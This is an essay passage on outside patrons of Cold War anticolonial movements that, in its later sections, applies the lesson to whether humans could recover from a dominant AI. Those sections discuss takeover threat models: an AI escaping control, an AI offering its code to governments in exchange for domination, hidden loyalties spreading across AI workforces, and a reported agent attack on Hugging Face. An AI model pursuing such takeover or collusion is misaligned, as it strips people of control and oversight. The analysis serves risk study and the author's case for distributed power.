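- In conventional wars, both sides have heavy weapons and hold front lines.
- In symmetric nonconventional wars, both sides are weak and lightly armed.

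About 66 per cent of the wars that began during the Cold War were irregular, compared with about 26 per cent of those that began after it. *Does Warfare Matter*, a follow-up study by the same two researchers, attributes the decline to the end of superpower rivalry rather than to national characteristics such as poverty, rough terrain or ethnic division.

Their explanation is that guerrilla war needs trained organizers, a shared doctrine and years of supplies, all of which the communist states had provided. According to a commentary published by CNAS (2013), an American security think tank, guerrilla war became less feasible without foreign patrons and the networks that came with them.

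This is good evidence that patrons made long rebellions possible, but weaker evidence that they made them succeed. The follow-up study found that governments win irregular wars more often than conventional ones. The Viet Minh and the PAIGC fit this pattern, since both did best after their patrons gave them weapons heavy enough that they no longer had to fight purely as guerrillas. But many of the 147 wars took place in independent states, where the government's soldiers could not withdraw to a home country overseas, as colonial troops could.

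### Did patrons pick the winners?

Movements with patrons might have won more often because patrons chose strong movements, which researchers call a selection effect. Suppose well-organized movements win 60 per cent of the time and badly organized ones win 30 per cent. If Moscow aids the well-organized movements and not the others, the movements with Soviet aid will win twice as often even if the aid has no effect.

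The southern African record looks suspicious in this respect. In January 1969 the Soviet-sponsored conference at Khartoum endorsed six movements as authentic, and by 1994 all of them except ZAPU were in government. Soviet officials had met most of the movements' leaders repeatedly and compared their claims with intelligence reports, so they were at least trying to choose well.

The patrons were not especially good at picking winners. Stalin doubted that Ho Chi Minh could achieve much. Soviet officials distrusted Eduardo Mondlane for years, backed the smaller party in Rhodesia, and had suspended aid to the MPLA shortly before it became the most likely winner in Luanda. Patrons also increased their help when a client was in trouble, as Moscow did after Cabral's murder and Cuba did in 1975. Much of the aid therefore goes to movements that are close to defeat, which makes aid look less useful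 than it is.

The before-and-after comparisons from single wars therefore deserve more weight than the totals. They are also imperfect, since armies learn with time, but a patron's choice between strong and weak movements cannot explain them.

### Help for the other side

Rivalry between the blocs also brought weapons and money to the rulers. By 1954 the United States was paying for France's war in Indochina, partly because China was aiding the Viet Minh. Kennedy put less pressure on Portugal than he wanted to because he needed its base in the Azores to confront the Soviet Union. Mobutu in Zaire and Savimbi in Angola obtained American support largely by opposing Soviet allies.

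In money terms, colonial rulers often received more aid than the rebels, but aid made the most difference to the side that lacked something a patron could ship. The Viet Minh had plenty of men and porters but lacked heavy guns, which China could send. France already had artillery and aircraft, and American dollars could not supply the soldiers it lacked.

The worst outcome for local people came when both sides had patrons willing to replace their losses. According to *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, which draws on Westad's history of the period, generous superpower aid to competing factions pushed countries into semi-permanent civil war. Angola fits this description until 1991, although its war resumed after most foreign support had ended. The same article says that the end of the Cold War finished off many leftist rebellions, which suggests that they had depended heavily on foreign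 help.

### South Africa and the end of apartheid

South Africa had governed itself since 1910, but its white minority denied the black majority the vote and strictly separated the races under a system called apartheid. The main movement against this was the African National Congress (ANC), founded in 1912. The government often portrayed the ANC as a tool of the Soviet Union.

The Russian archives do not support that description. *Russia and South Africa* (Arkhangelskaya, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) found no sign of contact between Moscow and the organized opposition to apartheid in the 1950s. Contact resumed only in July 1960, when the Soviet party invited a South African communist to visit. When two South African communist leaders asked for a Soviet opinion on armed struggle in late 1961, Nelson Mandela's group in the ANC and the South African Communist Party leadership had already decided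 on it. Boris Ponomarev, head of the Soviet party's International Department, answered, "You know better," according to Shubin.

Shubin, who also co-wrote the archive survey, puts official Soviet aid to the ANC between 1963 and 1990 at about 61 million roubles. Weapons and other military equipment accounted for 36 million and civilian goods for 16 million. Most of the rest paid for training and for Soviet specialists in Angola. The weapons included several thousand Kalashnikov rifles, 3,362 carbines, 6,000 pistols, 275 grenade launchers, 90 Grad-P rocket launchers and more than 40 Strela missile launchers. The total excludes gifts from the Soviet Communist Party and public organizations, and Shubin warns against converting it into dollars because Soviet weapons were unusually cheap.

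More than 2,000 ANC members trained in the Soviet Union. The earliest large groups, 328 people in all, went to a military college in Odessa between 1963 and 1965. According to a Soviet report, 30 of the 163 students in the second group could not read, and a third had already trained in countries such as China, Egypt or Algeria. Some classes needed two interpreters, one from Russian into English and another from English into an African language.

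The ANC received 36 million roubles in military equipment, roughly 40 per cent more than the PAIGC received in military aid for its whole war. Yet the ANC never held territory or seriously threatened the South African army. Its fighters had no safe way home, because until 1975 a belt of white-ruled territory separated South Africa from most of the independent states that might have sheltered them. Attempts to get fighters through Mozambique and Rhodesia failed in 1967 and 1968, as did a later plan to land them from the sea. When Tanzania closed the ANC's camps in 1969, no other African government would take the fighters, so they spent about two years in the Soviet Union on what Shubin calls "refresher courses".

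Soviet help kept the ANC's army in existence, and Western governments offered no substitute. A British Foreign Office circular allowed diplomats in Africa to speak to leaders of southern African movements if they met by chance on neutral ground, but forbade inviting them home. Mandela told a Russian visitor at an ANC conference in July 1991, "Without your support we would not be where we are now." He was being polite to a guest, but the record of closed camps and cautious diplomats suggests that he also meant it.

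On 2 February 1990 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, legalized the ANC and the Communist Party, and nine days later he released Mandela. De Klerk said then and in his memoirs that the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe had made these steps much safer. For decades his party had feared that the ANC would bring Soviet influence into government, and by early 1990 that danger had almost disappeared. The Soviet Union lasted until December 1991, but it was already withdrawing from conflicts abroad.

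De Klerk's claim helps explain why he moved when he did, but is less convincing on why he had to negotiate at all. A large uprising began in the black townships in 1984, foreign banks refused to renew loans in 1985, and the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986. South African ministers and officials had been talking to Mandela in prison for several years before the Berlin Wall fell. De Klerk also had an obvious reason to present a retreat as a well-timed choice.

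If he was even partly right, however, the Soviet connection sustained the ANC's army but also gave white voters and Western governments a reason to resist majority rule. This indirect effect was the opposite of the one in the British colonies, where fear of communism could be a reason to leave early. In South Africa, that fear helped the government hold on to power until the Soviet Union was too weak to seem a threat.

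### Russian claims in 2026

Russian officials now make much larger claims for the Soviet role. President Vladimir Putin told African leaders in Moscow on 28 October 2026 that Russia had "consistently supported" liberation movements in Africa (*Vladimir Putin's Speech at the Russia-Africa Summit*, Kommersant). The next day Konstantin Kosachev, a deputy speaker of Russia's upper house, claimed that the Soviet Union and Russia had done more than anyone for Africa's freedom (*Kosachev*, 2026, in the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty). In April the former diplomat Veniamin Popov told Sputnik that many countries in Asia and Africa gained independence "thanks to the efforts of the Soviet Union" (*What the West Hides About Soviet Role in De-Colonization*, 2026).

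Soviet support for anticolonial movements was inconsistent. Moscow pulled back from the anticolonial cause in the 1930s, Stalin took little interest in Africa after the war, and the Russian archives show no Soviet contact with the organized opposition to apartheid in the 1950s. Moscow also kept its distance from the Algerians for years to avoid offending France.

Popov's list of Soviet achievements is partly accurate. The Soviet Union did supply weapons and credits to help Egypt, and to help Angola against South Africa. But Popov also lists support for Indian independence, on which Moscow had very little influence, and claims that the Soviet Union drove the UN declaration of 1960. Khrushchev put the subject before the General Assembly, but the text it adopted came from Asian and African states.

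Kosachev's claim is easier to defend if he means military aid to the movements fighting Portugal and apartheid. But most of Africa's colonies became independent from Britain and France without Soviet arms. Historians such as Telepneva also give African leaders most of the credit for obtaining the aid and deciding how to use it. Shubin, who defends the Soviet record, agrees that Moscow neither started nor prompted the struggle. Some of the help also came from outside Russia, since the ANC's fighters trained in Odessa, in what is now Ukraine.

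The officials have present-day reasons for telling the story as they do. The summit's closing declaration committed Russia and its African partners to resist the "rewriting and falsification of history", according to The Insider's *Russia and Africa Agreed to Fight the "Rewriting of History" and Sanctions*. Russian and African scholars are working on a method for estimating the damage of colonial rule and plan to present preliminary results in 2027. Putin said at the summit that Russia had military agreements with 45 African states.

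RIA Novosti's *Putin on African Leaders' Words About Russia's Past Help* (2026) reported that African leaders at the summit thanked Moscow for its past help. The gratitude is reasonable for parties that came to power with Soviet weapons, but it does not show that their countries would otherwise have remained colonies.

### When patronage worked

The seven cases and South Africa suggest five conditions under which an outside patron made a large difference. These are rough generalizations from a few wars, and a movement could sometimes do without one of the conditions.

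- The patron could reach the fighting. In 1960 the Soviet Union could not sustain an airlift to Lumumba. Fifteen years later its ships and aircraft could supply Angola, and Cuba could send an army there. China could do much more in Vietnam, on its own border, than in Africa.

- The patron had a lasting motive. China wanted a friendly neighbour in Vietnam, and Soviet officials had staked socialism's reputation on liberation. A motive also set limits to the help. China stopped pressing for Vietnamese gains once it had its buffer, and Moscow urged patience on the African movements when its friends entered the government in Lisbon.

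- The weapons had a way in. The PAIGC had Guinea, and FRELIMO had Tanzania. The ANC had a willing supplier and thousands of rifles but no secure base near home for most of the struggle, and the Algerians had bases they could not easily cross from. Host governments therefore had almost as much power over a movement as its suppliers did.

- The recipient had something to offer in return. Indonesia offered its size and position, Ghana offered a possible model of socialism, and Cabral offered Moscow a well-run movement and support against China. The Papuans had little that either superpower wanted, and both sided with Indonesia.

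- The ruler was sensitive to the cost of fighting. This does not simply mean that the ruler was a democracy. Zhukov, who studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, found some evidence that democracies are more likely to succeed against insurgents, perhaps because they choose their wars more carefully. What mattered was whether people who could change the policy were bearing the cost. French voters could vote governments out. Portugal's had no such power, but the officers fighting in Africa could overthrow the dictatorship, and in April 1974 they did.

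## Whether humans under a dominant AI would have an outside patron

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) compare a possible AI takeover with the European conquest of the Americas, Africa and Australia. Nearly all the colonies in Africa and Asia eventually became independent, which raises the question of whether humans could recover too. A dominant AI would be an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that humans could no longer overrule by their own means. No such system exists, and experts disagree about whether one ever will.

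The history of communist support for anticolonial movements suggests one reason why recovery might be harder under an AI than under an empire:

1. Colonized peoples lost the power to overrule their rulers, and many later regained it.
2. Some regained it partly because their rulers had powerful rivals, who armed the rebels or gave the ruler's allies a reason to press for a settlement.
3. A dominant AI might have no rival of comparable strength.
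4. People living under it would then lack one means of recovery that some colonized peoples had.

Humans might still recover control without a patron, since many colonies became independent without one once their rulers were prepared to leave. Humans would likewise hardly need a patron if a dominant AI were prepared to give up control. The worrying case is an AI that would not, and its closest colonial counterparts are Portugal and the white governments of southern Africa, against which outside weapons made more difference.

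*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. An outside patron would be one such means.

### Colonial analogies and recovery

Colonial analogies for AI mostly concern how a small force can overcome a much larger society. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked at how a few Spanish and Portuguese commanders gained so much power so quickly. He warned that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, suggests that a country with sole control of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

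James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) adds the British in Australia and the partition of Africa. Miller writes in the conclusion that the losers had put themselves in positions that left them "very little room to recover". He later agreed in a comment on the essay that examples of successful defence would have made it stronger.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a milder comparison, describing a future in which human culture flourishes but loses influence, much as many Indigenous artists in North America produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Some of these peoples once had Britain as a patron. It fought beside the confederacy of the Shawnee leader Tecumseh against the United States in the War of 1812. At the peace talks of 1814, Britain first demanded a separate Indian territory as a buffer, then dropped the demand.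 No other power took Britain's place, and none of these peoples regained full independence. Their experience fits the patron argument, but settlers also came to far outnumber them, which never happened in Algeria or Angola.

Other writers use colonial language about AI for different purposes. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* describes a gap in knowledge between humans and AI, with all of humanity on the weaker side. Chatham House's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023) criticizes AI companies and the low pay of the workers who label their data. Companies have competitors and answer to governments, so the people they exploit may still find powerful allies.

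The patron argument is hard to find in print, although parts of it are familiar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to disable all its opponents' defences with little effort. That would leave no state strong enough to be anyone's patron. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect humans to lose control of such an AI permanently, but their argument rests on the AI's power over humans, not on its lack of rivals.

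### One AI without a peer

If one AI were stronger than everyone else combined, the people under it would by definition have no patron. Amadori and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for such a ruler, a "singleton", a single decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Such an AI could therefore stop humans from building a second AI to oppose it.

Four of the five conditions under which patrons made a large difference cannot be met without a patron, because they concern its reach, its motive, its supply route and what the recipient could offer it. The fifth, a ruler who is sensitive to the losses and expense of fighting, could still help humans who rebelled alone, but it looks unlikely to hold. A dominant AI would face no voters like France's and perhaps no officers like Portugal's. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people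 might use AI to seize a state, argues that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems replaced those people, strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work.

A dominant AI would also have no home country to withdraw to. Most white South Africans had none either. Their government still negotiated, but it depended on black workers and foreign lenders. An AI that ran its own factories and power stations might not depend on human workers or lenders.

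The main dispute is whether a single AI could gain such a lead. The dominance doctrine depends on a series of predictions. AI systems would take over most AI research, which would speed up progress. The leader's systems would then improve faster than anyone else's, and even a small lead would grow until rivals could not catch up. The leader would use its advantage to develop weapons that its opponents could not resist. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that an AI that escaped human control might become dominant instead of the country that built it. They think humans could stop it only before it became superintelligent.

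They also report serious doubts about the chain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even from a superintelligence, and others expect spies to erode any lead. Supporters of the replacement doctrine, the third view Amadori and colleagues describe, expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the means to prevail over all others. If the doubters are right, a ruling AI would probably have rivals, though it is unclear whether any of them would help its subjects.

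### Several AI systems of similar strength

If there were instead several AI systems of roughly equal strength, each controlling territory and industry, people under one could look to another for help. The rival could probably reach them, and it could send software, designs and instructions over a network far faster than Soviet ships carried rifles. But the ruling AI could block local networks, as France fenced Algeria's borders, and weapons would still have to be physically brought in.

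A rival AI might help humans in order to weaken a competitor. That motive would last only as long as the competition, and the rival could achieve its aim without the humans winning. If developers had succeeded in training a rival to care about human welfare, as they try to do, it would have a reason to help people whatever its competitors did. That motive has no close parallel in the Cold War, and it could make the AI a more faithful patron than the Soviet Union or China was.

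Humans would have trouble recognizing a well-intentioned AI patron, however. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so an AI's good conduct is weak evidence of good intentions. Amílcar Cabral, by contrast, had known his Soviet and Czechoslovak contacts for years and could judge them as one person judges another.

The hardest condition for humans to meet is having something to offer a patron. Cold War patrons wanted things that people could provide, such as fighters, votes at the United Nations or a model of socialism. A rival AI that could build its own drones would have little use for human guerrillas. People might still know useful things about the AI that ruled them, or live close enough to its power lines and data centres to damage them. The rival might also find territory easier to hold if the inhabitants cooperated. But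 these advantages would shrink as robots took over physical work, and people could end up with as little to offer as the Papuans of West New Guinea.

Rivalry between AIs could still help people who received no outside aid. A long revolt would use up resources that the ruling AI needed against its competitors, so it might make concessions to avoid one. An AI without rivals would not have this reason to concede. But another party might benefit from the rivalry instead of the people under the AI's rule, as Indonesia did when it gained control of West New Guinea.

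Rivals can also make a deal. Miller describes the European states as dividing Africa "by negotiating among themselves". They agreed on rules for claiming territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, where no African government had a seat. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might enable countries to make binding commitments. If AI systems could similarly bind themselves to one another, they could divide territory and trust each other to respect the division. They would then have less reason to arm each other's subjects. This is speculative, and a binding agreement could just as well protect humans if one of the parties wanted it to.

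METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. All of the agents were OpenAI's, so the incident is weak evidence of how rival systems would treat each other. If rivals joined forces, they would amount to one dominant AI, and their subjects would again have no outside patron.

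### An AI that rules only some countries

The colonial record is most useful for a world in which an AI ruled some countries while others stayed free. Free governments could supply weapons and host camps and supply routes along their borders. They would have a strong and lasting motive because, like China in 1950, they would fear being attacked themselves.

People under the AI would also have more to offer, because they could tell free governments how it operated and keep it occupied. Their labour would matter less, because the patrons would be human governments with refugees to house and voters with relatives across the border. Four of the five conditions could therefore hold, at least for a time. The ruler's sensitivity to losses from fighting is again the doubtful one, though an AI with enemies on its borders would have more reason to avoid a damaging revolt.

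The free countries would have to remain strong enough to help. Forethought warns that rapid AI progress might give one country such extreme dominance over all others that the leaders of a coup there could take control of the rest of the world. The warning is about human leaders with loyal AI systems, but an AI acting for itself could use the same advantage. A divided world might then soon come under a single ruler, and the free countries might have months to act, whereas anticolonial movements had decades.

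Fear of a larger war limited what Khrushchev sent, and it would also limit what free governments sent. A government facing an AI with nuclear weapons would have at least as much reason for caution as he did. It would probably prefer to help secretly, but secret help was too little in the Congo.

The AI might also become a patron itself. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. Weak or isolated governments might accept for the same reason Sékou Touré turned to Moscow after France cut Guinea off.

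An outside patron can turn on the people it helps, as the Spanish did in Mexico. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. Many of his local allies wanted to be rid of Aztec rule, and his support made this possible. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

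Guinea and Ghana could send Soviet officials home because Moscow was far away and had no army there, but Spain's allies in Mexico could not get rid of the Spanish. Humans who accepted one AI's help against another would probably be unable to get rid of their patron either, unless they could still shut it down. In that case it would be closer to a weapon than a patron, because they would not be under its control.

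### How widely AI capability is spread

In 2026 no developer had a long lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many language model tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a report on Epoch's figures from mid-2026, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

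This is good evidence that no AI system today is unrivaled, but it overstates the number of independent powers. The count is of models, not companies, so it rises even when a company overtakes its own earlier model. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, so one government could in principle take control of all the leading developers. Several companies under one government would be less useful to humans seeking an outside patron than two governments that distrust each other.

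China is the obvious second power. Over the same period, its best models trailed the American ones by an average of seven months, with a gap of four to fourteen months. Some capable models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A government or resistance group that already had a copy could use it without the developer's permission if it had enough computing power.

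How much a gap of a few months matters depends on what happens when AI systems do most AI research. The follower stays close enough to act as a rival if everyone keeps progressing at a similar pace, but a seven-month gap could make it irrelevant if progress accelerates sharply for whoever is ahead, as the dominance doctrine predicts. Test scores cannot show which will happen, and they do not measure weapons, factories or computing power. The present spread of capability makes several competing powers more likely than a single one in the near term, but it is a poor guide to what would follow a sudden acceleration.

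### How much a missing patron would matter

The colonial record gives some reason to think that humans would lose less by having no patron than the argument implies. Patrons usually came late. France invaded Algeria in 1830, more than 120 years before communist weapons reached the FLN, and it annexed part of southern Vietnam in 1862, nearly ninety years before China began to arm the Viet Minh. Patrons also served their own interests, and in Angola their rivalry prolonged the war. Humans caught between rival AI systems could suffer in the same way, and from far more destructive weapons.

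If the fear is that humans would lose control permanently, even a late and selfish patron would be better than none. Vietnam and Algeria became independent because France's advantage did not last, but an AI might be able to keep its advantage. Forethought argues that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals, and an AI that ruled for itself might do the same. If its advantage grew every year, waiting for a patron would be a much worse strategy than it was under France.

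Unlike colonized peoples, humans start out in control of the systems that might one day rule them. The Aztecs had no say in how Spain built its ships or trained its soldiers, but people today can still try to keep any single AI, company or government from becoming strong enough to do without the others. Forethought recommends that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that governments avoid a single centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, states and companies, and dividing power so that each can check the others.

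Miller's essay gives an example of how such a balance can protect a weak party. By the late nineteenth century the Ottoman Empire was short of money and losing territory, but Britain, Russia and other powers helped it survive because each feared that a rival would take Constantinople. Miller uses the case to warn that people might keep a dangerous AI running because they feared the chaos of shutting it down. The case also suggests that rivalry can preserve a weak state's independence before anyone has conquered it, which is far easier than restoring it afterwards. But the protection was unreliable, since the same powers also took Ottoman land.

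Several centres of power would help only if they were independent of each other. Forethought warns that a few compromised systems could pass hidden loyalties on to a whole AI workforce, so an army's AI systems might all be loyal to one master even if they came from three suppliers. Rendall and colleagues argue that competition encourages developers to neglect safety, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. Keeping more developers at the frontier could therefore give humans a possible patron, but also make it more likely that an AI comes to dominate them.
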